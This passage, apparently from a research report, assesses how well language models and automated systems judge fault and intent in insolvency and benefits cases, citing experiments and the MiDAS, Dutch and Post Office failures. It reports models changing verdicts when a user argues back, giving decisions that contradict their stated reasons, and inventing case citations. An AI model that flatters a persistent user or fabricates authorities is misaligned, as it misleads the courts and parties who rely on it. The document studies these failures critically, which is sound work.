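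Even with those results, many wrong findings would remain hidden. A director who has lost his company may not appeal because he cannot afford to, because he never wants to run a business again and so accepts a two-year disqualification, or because a well-written judgment persuades him that he would lose. Errors in a director's favour can also remain hidden, because a Spanish file that closes as "fortuitous" when nobody proposed otherwise cannot be appealed.

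In a better test, researchers would invent case files, deciding in advance what the director knew, and compare the findings of judges who used the tool with those of judges who did not. The cases would not be real, but the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong about intent.

### The Insolvency Bot

The Insolvency Bot is a research tool for the insolvency law of England and Wales. *Prompt Engineering and Provision of Context in Domain Specific Use of GPT* (Ribary, Krause and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of about 6,000 texts, covering insolvency and company statutes, official forms and 198 cases. The software splits a question into sentences, converts each into an embedding, and retrieves the closest statute sections, forms and cases. It then passes them to GPT-4 and instructs it to answer as an insolvency lawyer.

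An academic who had not worked on the bot wrote twelve test questions. The bot scored 47% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 21%. With the older GPT-3.5, the bot scored 30% and the model alone scored 20%.

The legal material clearly helped, but the test was weak because the academic wrote the marking scheme after seeing the answers (in shuffled order) and GPT-4 did the marking. The system was weakest at finding cases. Only 24% of the cases it retrieved for the test questions were relevant, and it found 33% of those it should have found. All the models tested are now old, so the scores don't show what a current version could do. The gain from adding the right statutes is more likely to last, because without them a general model can easily apply American law to a question about English law.

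According to Fast Data Science's web page *Insolvency Bot*, the tool is meant for directors, creditors and insolvency professionals, and the team wants to cover European and Asian countries as well. An English director in trouble could use it to learn about wrongful trading before it is too late. A saved conversation might later become evidence against him, since it would show what he had read about the risk and when.

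### What American judges use AI for

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly. Bankruptcy judges used AI more often than respondents overall, with about a third of the 31 who replied using it at least weekly.

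Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. The same number reported using it to "make decisions", and 4.5% to "inform decisions". The survey did not establish what they meant by these phrases.

These figures are only a rough guide to current use, because 78% of the sample did not reply and new models have come out in the year since. They may also be too low for judges' offices as a whole, because some judges did not know what their staff were doing. One judge described a clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI memo were fake.

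### Predicting the outcome

AI can also use past judgments to forecast what a court will decide. Steffek (2024), in *A Story of Two Holy Grails*, distinguishes predicting who wins from predicting details, such as how long a court will disqualify a director. The aim is to predict what a real court will do, even if an ideal court would decide differently.

A forecast of the outcome helps the parties decide whether to settle. If the director has a 70% chance of having to pay 150,000 euros, according to the forecast, his expected loss is 105,000 euros. An agreement to pay 80,000 may therefore suit him, and the creditors get their money sooner.

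The same forecast gives the judge no reason to rule against him, because it shows only that courts usually rule against other directors in similar positions. A Spanish judgment has to state the cause on which it rests, and "70% of similar directors lost" is not a cause. The figure also doesn't help the judge decide whether the bank promised credit. A judge might still use a forecast as a check after reaching a decision. If the judge has chosen a disqualification of twelve years and courts normally impose three in similar cases, the difference is worth examining.

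It is hard to establish how well AI predicts court decisions. In a study of UK employment tribunals co-written by Steffek, human experts scored 67% on a combined measure of accuracy and the best model scored 56%, though current models are much stronger. Steffek knew of no study that predicted court decisions in insolvency law. *Predicting Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Case Outcomes* comes close. It used public data on over 100,000 American reorganisation cases, and its models predicted how a case would end with about 75% accuracy. Always guessing that a case would be dismissed or converted to another procedure would have been right about 55% of the time. The models did not predict who was to blame.

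Many impressive results in predicting judgments come from tests that are too easy. Steffek reports a review of over 150 papers on the subject, which found that only about 7% actually predicted judgments. Most took the facts from the judgment itself, which the judge had written after forming an opinion. A judgment against the director might describe "a sale to his brother at a derisory price", and one in his favour "an urgent sale to pay wages". A model can guess the result from either phrase alone. That wording is not available before the hearing, when the parties have only the emails, the accounts and two conflicting stories.

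### The cases that are missing

Published judgments are also a skewed sample of what happens to insolvent companies. In Pakistan, nobody systematically digitises lower-court judgments, so JudgeGPT's collection relies heavily on higher courts. In Spain, an insolvency that closes as "fortuitous" without opposition leaves no judgment in which a court weighs the director's explanation.

Suppose 100 insolvent companies sold vehicles to a director's relative (these figures are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones). In 80 cases the administrator accepts the explanation and closes the file. The other 20 go to judgment, and the court finds 15 culpable. A tool that searches the judgments will report that courts ruled against the director in 75% of similar cases. That is correct for the judgments, but across all 100 cases the share is only 15%. An administrator who reads "75%" may propose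 "culpable" in a case that colleagues would have closed, and the director would have to pay for a defence.

Better models cannot fix this, because the cases are missing from the collection. Steffek suggests that, before any decision, the parties or judges could write anonymised summaries of the facts for public use. In Spain, anonymised versions of the administrators' reports would give research tools examples of sales at low prices that had an acceptable explanation.

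## How well do language models judge fault and intent?

Researchers usually test language models as judges by giving them a short written case and comparing their decisions with people's. Few of these experiments concern intent, and the main ones do not involve insolvency. They still help show which parts of a judge's work models do well, and where a good score would reveal little about the building-supplies director's case.

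### Two experiments with federal judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Across its four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

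Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, as had been the case with law students. Sympathy, rather than precedent, influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. The 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight per version, so the size of the effect among judges is uncertain.

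Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. In the case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in a traffic accident. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while 61 federal judges did so in 52% of cases. The judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule, though the difference was not statistically significant.

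Posner is cautious about concluding that GPT-5 is the better judge. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he accepted that some of the judges had made factual or legal errors, but suggested that the model's perfect consistency may be a weakness. Law students apply rules rigidly too, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. In his view, judging has always depended partly on experience and social context, whereas models learn from the "official story" that judges tell in their published opinions. A newspaper column reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the judges' departures from the law may show either their fallibility or their wisdom.

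The answer probably differs between the two experiments. Letting a war-crimes appeal depend on whether the defendant seems likeable is hard to defend. But where the law sets a standard, marking judges' answers right or wrong makes sense only if the standard clearly leads to one result, and "gross negligence" often doesn't.

Indifference to sympathy would sometimes be an advantage in an insolvency case, because irrelevant details about a director's character can change what people conclude about his state of mind. But a fact that makes someone sympathetic may also be evidence. The building-supplies director spent much of the van money on wages for fourteen people, which makes him more likeable and also makes it less likely that he was hiding assets from creditors. A good judge would weigh the payments as evidence of his intent without being swayed by sympathy. Neither experiment tested whether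 a model can do this, because the researchers made the sympathetic details legally irrelevant.

### What counts as reasonable

A judge deciding whether a director was grossly negligent needs some idea of how a careful person would have behaved. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six companies for the "reasonable" amount in 25 situations, such as the number of hours' notice that a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered every question twenty times, without giving reasons. About half of 500 people answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount instead.

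The models' typical answers were mostly within the range of the human ones. For the acceptable delay to a building project, the researchers found no detectable difference. But the models varied much less than people did. Nearly all of them gave the landlord 24 hours, for instance, which means that they treated a standard as if it were a rule. On some questions the typical answers also differed:

| Question | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
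|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no median was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a gap between 10 days and 90. The models may have been recalling a rule, since US immigration law also sets a period of 90 days for carrying out a removal order.

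The researchers see a lean towards governments and companies in these answers, but call it tentative because they did not design the questions to detect it. It is unclear whom this lean would favour in an insolvency, because the director ran a company but the largest creditors may be a bank and the tax office. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

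On other questions, models disagree with each other far more than would be acceptable among judges. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions, in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal was available and the other side would be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. If a court asked a model whether a director had treated his suppliers acceptably, the answer might therefore depend mainly on which model the court used.

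In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments with language models in place of people. Each session had no memory of the others, so Arbel could randomly assign different versions of a story to separate sessions without a model's answer to one version affecting its answer to another. In nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts, the models reproduced several patterns of lay judgement that legal textbooks do not teach. When they assessed negligence, for example, their judgements depended more on whether someone had behaved as others do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost.

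The models were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. Their numerical ratings exaggerated some effects and understated others. This is a serious limitation for insolvency classification, because ordinary and gross negligence differ in degree. A model might recognise that people blame a director for not getting the bank's promise in writing but greatly overestimate how much they blame him.

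Arbel proposes that judges consult such simulations as they would a dictionary, and justify any departure from what ordinary people seem to think. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise the related hope that judges will rely less on their own subjective choices if they use models to find empirical evidence of what legal texts mean. Choosing a model is itself a subjective choice, as the contract experiment shows. A more basic problem arises in a commercial court, where the question is what a careful director would have done. Most people have never run a company, so even an accurate simulation of their opinions would be only mildly useful.

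### How far a good advocate can sway a model

In a contested classification, a model would have to weigh the administrator's report against the director's answer. Judges should be open to good arguments, but the result should not depend too much on who had the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much models' decisions depend on who argues each side. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty "judges" (models with different settings) then decided the cases from a summary of the facts and one argument per side.

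The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each would win about half of its cases if the arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, it won between 63% and about 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two sides. In another test, they asked each model to decide without any arguments, then started again and gave it only an argument for the opposite result. The table shows five of the twenty judges.

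| Model acting as judge | Wins for the stronger advocate, most unequal pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order changed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

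More than half of GPT-5-nano's verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties, so its verdicts seem to have been more or less random. The first column is therefore misleading where it shows GPT-5-nano as the hardest model to sway. The large models at the top of the table were more consistent, and their verdicts probably did reflect a judgment of each case.

Some of their changes may also be due to chance. When given no arguments, Gemini departed from its usual answer in 8% of trials. At that rate, two runs of the same case would disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so chance alone could explain the 11% in the table. Claude departed from its usual answer in only 3% of trials, so chance would change its answer at most about 6% of the time. Its 18% therefore suggests that the order affected its answers, though the order has no legal significance.

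Claude also reversed its decisions more often in conversation. It did so in 55% of trials when the researchers showed it its own first decision and then argued against it as a user would, compared with 11% when they presented the same kind of argument afresh. An administrator who argues with a model until it agrees that the van sale was fraudulent has therefore learned very little about whether it was. It would be better to put the opposing argument to the model in a new session.

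We can't tell how many of these verdicts were right, because the cases had divided experienced judges. The quality of the arguments was also hard to judge. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more often than chance. But both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as the models had. Advocates that had the arguments from the real case also won slightly more often than those without them, so legal content had some influence on the models' verdicts. Occasionally, though, a model named a winner that contradicted the reasoning it had just given. Posner warned in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

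Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same arguments, so the models may be no easier to sway than people. The building-supplies director still faces a clear risk, because the administrator writes such reports for a living and the director may have no money left for a good lawyer.

### The Polish examination

Writing a judgment is harder than naming the winning party. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 examination for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which resolves disputes over public contracts. The models took the exam after the human candidates, under the same time limits, and the official committee marked the models' answers. Unlike the candidates, the models could search legislation and earlier rulings.

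In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment from a case description. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the drafts, giving it the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Model | Total from the committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o (of 100) | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
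| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found non-existent articles, irrelevant case law and, in GPT-4.1's draft, a legal problem that was not in the case. At first glance, its members had thought the drafts valid. A busy judge who reads such a draft only once may think the same.

Some of the committee's other complaints, such as missing signatures, have little to do with legal reasoning. The paper also reports that Claude lost credit for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one. Both drafts were for the same case, so at least one of these criticisms must be wrong or misreported. The very low marks are therefore less exact than they look, though a great many such errors would have to be corrected to raise any of the drafts to 50.

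Although GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, it gave all three drafts nearly the same high score, which is a reason for caution about using one model to check another. AI marking worked better in the JudgeGPT trial, but the opinions in that trial came from human judges. A model that can rank competent work may still miss legal errors in a fluent draft.

The same models did very well on formal checks. In 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 identified dates, fees, notifications and similar details with about 98% accuracy. In an insolvency, it would be useful for finding when a company filed and which accounts were missing. In the written part, it failed at choosing the relevant provisions and connecting them to the facts. The sample for that part was very small, with each model making one attempt at one case.

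### Direct tests of intent

None of these experiments required a model to work out what somebody knew or wanted. Few studies have tested directly how well models judge intent, and there seems to be no published test in which models sort conduct into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, as lay Americans did in the studies of the Model Penal Code.

The closest research is on the Knobe effect, which is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if the person foresaw it and did not care about it in either case. Suppose a director sells a warehouse to raise cash, knowing that this will ruin a neighbouring café. Many people would say he ruined the café intentionally. Fewer would say he helped it intentionally if he knew the sale would double its trade.

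In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for this effect in small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones. In one, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model had to rate from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The researchers ran the scenarios 283 times per model to match the number of people in an earlier study.

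The researchers tested each model before and after finetuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Before finetuning, the models' intent ratings for harmful and beneficial effects largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three models rated the harmful effects as more intentional. The researchers conclude that finetuning passes on a human bias. But the earlier versions may simply have been poor at the task, in which case their similar ratings don't show that they were unbiased.

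Raimondi and colleagues also eliminated the effect without retraining. As the finetuned model processed a scenario, they replaced the activity in one critical layer with that of the earlier version. This is promising for developers, but a court that rents a commercial model normally cannot access its layers.

Whether the bias produces a legal error depends on the test for intent. If knowing that a result will follow is enough, the man with the gadget did intend the deaths, and a high rating is correct. The danger for a director arises when his knowledge is in dispute, because a model might more readily conclude that he foresaw the creditors' losses if they were large, although their size is weak evidence of what he foresaw. The scenarios cannot test for this, since each one states what the person knew.

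*Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2024) uses a prompt that comes closer to a court's task. The model must infer the defendant's state of mind from a description of the facts, distinguishing intent from two forms of negligence. In the first, the person carelessly fails to foresee the consequences. In the second, the person foresees them but believes they can be avoided, which is roughly what the building-supplies director says about the bank loan. However, the prompt is meant to help predict a judgment, and a correct prediction does not show that the model got the state of mind right.

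A better test would score each part of the finding separately. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that recklessness involves a subjective question, whether the person was aware of the risk, and an objective one, whether taking it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have acted. The reasonableness studies have some bearing on the objective question but don't help with the subjective one, on which a director's honesty usually depends.

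### From a short scenario to a real director

Applying settled law to settled facts is the ability that carries over best. Suppose a judge has already found that the building-supplies director should have known of the insolvency on 1 June, that he filed on 1 December, and that he offered no evidence about fault or causation. A model could check whether the draft judgment correctly applies the presumption for late filing. GPT-5's perfect score in the choice-of-law cases is a good reason to expect it to do this well.

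Good results on short written scenarios are weak evidence that a model can be trusted to make findings of intent at trial. An experimenter can write "the director knew that the bank would refuse", and readers have to accept it. At a trial, the parties dispute whether the director knew. The judge might have, for example, a bookkeeper's warning that the director may not have read, a phone call that nobody recorded, and testimony from the director's brother, who has an obvious reason to support him. Most of the judge's work is deciding whom to believe, and a scenario that states the facts doesn't test this.

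A model can also match average opinion and still be wrong. If 70 of 100 people think that relying on a phone call from a bank is grossly negligent, a model that gives the same answer matches the majority opinion, but its answer does not establish whether the bank called this director or what it promised. A model that copies people's judgments also copies their mistakes, such as their readiness to punish recklessness where the law requires knowledge.

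Measuring the accuracy of findings of intent would also require knowing what the director actually intended, which is rarely possible in real cases. Occasionally a message turns up after the judgment that shows a director admitting what he was doing, but most directors who deceive their creditors leave no written admission.

These scores will soon be outdated. GPT-4o is from 2024, and most of the other models in these experiments are from 2025. Models of late 2026 are much stronger and might well pass the Polish examination or hardly react to the order of the arguments. They can also read a complete case file, which none of these experiments required. But there are still no verified answers against which to check their judgments of real directors, so a higher score on short scenarios would leave the same doubt about those judgments. Whether even excellent accuracy would justify leaving the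 decision to a machine is a separate question.

An administrator can run some useful checks on a model without knowing the right answer. They can run the same file through it ten times, put the director's account first in half of the runs, and change details that should not matter, such as the director's nationality or the make of his car. If the conclusion about the van sale changes, it is unreliable. The administrator can then add evidence that should matter, such as an email in which the bank confirms the loan, and see whether the model becomes less likely to find fault. If a model passes both checks, its answer would depend on the evidence, but it could still be wrong about what the director believed.

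## What happened when agencies let a program or a threshold decide intent?

Public agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands made thousands of findings of intent without anyone seriously considering what the person had known. Officials later rejected most of the findings they reviewed. Michigan used a program that followed decision trees, and Dutch officials at one point used only the size of the debt. Neither agency used anything like a language model. The cases concerned benefits, but when people became insolvent, the findings affected who could get out of debt.

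### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It could penalise people for fraud only if they had misled it intentionally, so each finding of fraud was also a finding about a state of mind. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of December 2020, describes how the program arrived at one:

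1. The program compared what employers had reported with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. It recorded the same if the claimant ticked certain options, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose.
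4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took part of the person's wages.

The court noted that the program could not determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone. The finding of intent came entirely from the third step, where the agency had decided in advance what silence or a ticked box would mean.

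The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency on catching fraud. It wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. It suggested removing some answers that led to a finding of an innocent explanation, such as a mistake. But it also recommended explaining the accusation clearly and having an examiner review each proposed decision. The agency's new form gave no facts about the allegation and no warning that silence would count as fraud.

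People had many reasons for not answering. The program searched claims from the previous six years. Some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts, according to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Kristen Mendyk's went to an address she had left. The program then moved her cases from one stage to the next within seconds, late in the evening, and the agency charged her $9,355 in benefits and $22,702 in penalties. She later accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake.

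Patti Jo Cahoo is a less sympathetic example because she admitted deleting some of the agency's email alerts. But the questionnaire arrived in 2014, the year after she stopped receiving benefits, so ignoring an email then is poor evidence that she had lied in 2013.

The program treated a failure to answer as proof of a deliberate lie, and an invented example shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people with a mismatch in their records lied on purpose, and 60% of the liars and 50% of the others fail to answer. The people who fail to answer then include 90 liars and 425 others, so silence raises the probability of a lie only from 15% to about 17%.

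Some of the mismatches were also errors. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, a magazine investigation, describes Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks he was unemployed.

### How many of the findings were wrong?

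Michigan Public, a radio station, reports in *State review* that the system flagged 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. It adds that a state review of some of those cases found the system wrong 93% of the time, the best-known figure. Undark puts that review at about 22,000 cases, so the 93% does not apply to all 53,633.

The state published fuller results in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover October 2013 to August 2015 and give separate figures for cases that the program handled alone and cases that also went to an investigator:

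| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals, bringing the total to 67,739 cases involving 49,910 people. The case total is higher than the earlier figure of 53,633, and neither source explains the difference.

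The 93% and 85% reversal rates are compatible. If the 22,000 cases reviewed first were among the 40,195, the state reversed about 20,500 of them (93%) and about 13,700 of the remaining 18,200 (75%). Across both rows of the table, the state reversed about 70% of the findings.

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The program was often right about the overpayment, which can largely be established from records, but wrong about the intent. A reviewer who checked only the sums would have found it fairly reliable.

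The investigators may have helped halve the error rate, but the program selected the cases they received, and those may have been stronger to begin with. The federal court also found that staff could make findings by applying the same decision trees. An investigator who follows a rule that silence means fraud will get the same result as the program. A reversal rate of 44% is still very bad for accusations of fraud.

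### Appeals, lawsuits and the settlement

Anyone could formally appeal, but the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a local television report. In one month of 2014, the agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 phone calls unanswered, according to Undark, which cites the state auditor. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. By the time he got through on the phone, he had missed the deadline for appealing. A judge eventually dismissed the charge, but Russell had already declared bankruptcy.

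Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the decision trees for fraud, according to a 2021 ruling in the *Cahoo* case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the program was labeling matters such as late filing as fraud. The following month, a U.S. Department of Labor official told her that every finding of fraud first required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation.

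In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit over fraud findings made by computer. Under the terms in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency had to send findings by post as well as email, write clearer forms and delay collection while an appeal was pending. It was already reviewing the old cases, and by August it was refunding more than 20.8 million dollars. In a separate state class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay another 20 million dollars.

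The claimants in *Cahoo* were less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let them pursue the claim that the state had taken their property without notice or a hearing. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the same court ruled that the two remaining officials were immune, because it was not clearly established in law that their forms and procedures were inadequate. The four claimants left by then had all received some notice and could have appealed before the state took any money. The judges expressly did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, so the case leaves open whether a state may infer intent from an unanswered questionnaire.

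The fraud findings also mattered in bankruptcy. A debtor can normally have old debts cancelled, but the agency could ask the court to make an exception for debts that arose from fraud. Its bankruptcy unit prepared the files for the state's lawyers and, according to the 2021 ruling, had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. The agency opposed the cancellation of Cahoo's debt in January 2017 and reconsidered her case about a month later. Mendyk signed an agreement in which she admitted fraud and promised to pay $6,793.70. She may have signed because she was guilty or because she wanted the matter to end. A later court could not tell which from the admission, although it would look like much better evidence than an unanswered form.

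### The Dutch label of intent or gross negligence

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits for childcare, rent and health insurance, and reclaims overpayments. People who could not afford to repay could ask for a personal payment plan based on their means, but the authority refused if it attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*).

Intent and gross negligence had legal definitions close to those used in insolvency. According to *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, intent included knowingly accepting a considerable chance of the wrongful result. Gross negligence meant blame bordering on intent, such as serious carelessness, and did not require fraud. An official therefore had to consider what the parent knew or should have understood.

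The label increased how much people had to pay. Suppose a mother owes 6,000 euros and can spare 60 a month. Under a personal plan, she pays 1,440 over two years and the authority stops actively collecting the other 4,560, though for three more years it can deduct that debt from certain refunds and back payments. With the label, she has to pay the full 6,000 in 24 instalments of 250. If she misses them, the authority can seize her car or force the sale of her home.

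Assessing each request took time, so officials used thresholds. They normally granted a personal plan below a certain debt and looked for blame only above it. In February 2016, when they had a backlog, the managers of the national collection centre approved a "simplified" procedure. From 10 to 22 February, staff were to assume blame for any childcare benefit debt above 3,000 euros a year and send a letter without investigating further or giving reasons. For other benefits, the threshold was a total of 5,000 euros.

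The auditors found that about 990 people received the label in this period. For about 920 of them, the file contained no substantive reason for the label, only a note referring to the managers' February 2016 decision.

The thresholds changed so often that the date of the decision could settle the question of blame. The table follows a parent who owed 4,000 euros in childcare benefit for a single year, with no other debts and no earlier finding of intent:

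| Date of the decision | Result for the parent |
|---|---|
| 18 January to 4 February 2016 | Staff assess whether the parent was to blame |
| 5 to 9 February | Personal payment plan, with no assessment |
| 10 to 22 February | Intent or gross negligence, with no assessment |
| From 23 February | Personal payment plan, with no assessment |

The parent is the same in every row. In a letter to parliament, Directoraat-Generaal Belastingdienst's *Onderzoeksrapport ADR* (2021), the two state secretaries responsible accepted that the practice was only meant to keep the workload manageable and should never have happened.

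Those two weeks were the crudest part of a bigger failure. According to the parliamentary inquiry's report, Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. The government reviewed a sample and considered 94% of the labels in it unjustified by later standards. That figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded the reason or explained it to the parents, so it does not mean that 94% of the people were blameless. It does mean that hardly any of the labels in the sample could be relied on as findings.

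Parents often received the label because they had reported too late that childcare had stopped. A large debt was also weak evidence of guilt. The benefit depended on income, so the poorest parents received the most and had the most to repay, and a threshold based on the amount tended to select poor families.

In the Dutch benefits scandal, often cited as a failure of AI, the authority used a self-learning model to choose benefit applications for checking. But when the auditors examined a selection of cases, they found no payment plan that had been refused because of the model's score. Managers facing a backlog made the rule of February 2016, and staff could have applied it without a computer.

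### Automatic refusals of debt settlement

The tax authority also used thresholds when people tried to settle all their debts. In the Netherlands, a debt counsellor first asks every creditor how much the person owes and then proposes an out-of-court settlement. People normally have to attempt this before they can apply for debt restructuring through the courts. One condition for restructuring was that they had acted in good faith, so it also depended on a judgement about their conduct.

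From March 2015 the authority used a program to prepare and send these statements. If a debt exceeded the threshold, the program added a ground for refusal, such as culpable conduct or lack of good faith, and sent the counsellor a letter refusing cooperation, which no employee had looked at. The threshold was 3,000 euros in March, 7,500 in April and 10,000 in June, so the program would have added a ground for refusal for a debt of 5,000 euros in March but not in April.

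In June 2016, the authority introduced human review for childcare benefit debts between 7,000 and 19,500 euros, but debts above 19,500 euros still led to an automatic refusal. A pop-up window showed employees possible grounds for refusing, and they chose a letter with or without those grounds. The authority kept no record of which letters an employee had seen. When the counsellor later submitted a proposal, staff often copied the earlier result.

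In July 2018 the policy changed so that blame for the debt was only one consideration, and the main question was whether the person was offering as much as they could. Nobody updated the program. By 2021 the authority was analysing about 400,000 letters to find out how many people it had wrongly refused.

To get a review, a debtor had to ask for one with the counsellor's help. Many people in that position don't open their letters, and a letter accusing them of bad faith is unlikely to change that.

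### The Post Office convictions

The British Post Office cases went further, because they ended in criminal convictions. From 1999, the sub-postmasters who ran branches used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When it showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster of theft, fraud or false accounting, all of which require dishonesty. Courts convicted more than 900 people, most in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

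The Post Office's Horizon system had faults that could create shortfalls. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. The Post Office had treated shortfalls in an unreliable system as real losses and left the accused to prove that no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

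A rule of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that the computer worked unless evidence shows otherwise. A sub-postmaster had little chance of finding such evidence, since the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. The 2024 statute did not change the presumption, but in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to reform it.

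A director whose company used faulty accounting software could face the same difficulty. If the ledger shows 15,000 euros less than the bank statements, the administrator should consider a software error before asking where the director put the money.

### What would a better model have changed?

In each case, an institution recorded a fact that was easy to obtain and treated it as proof of a state of mind:

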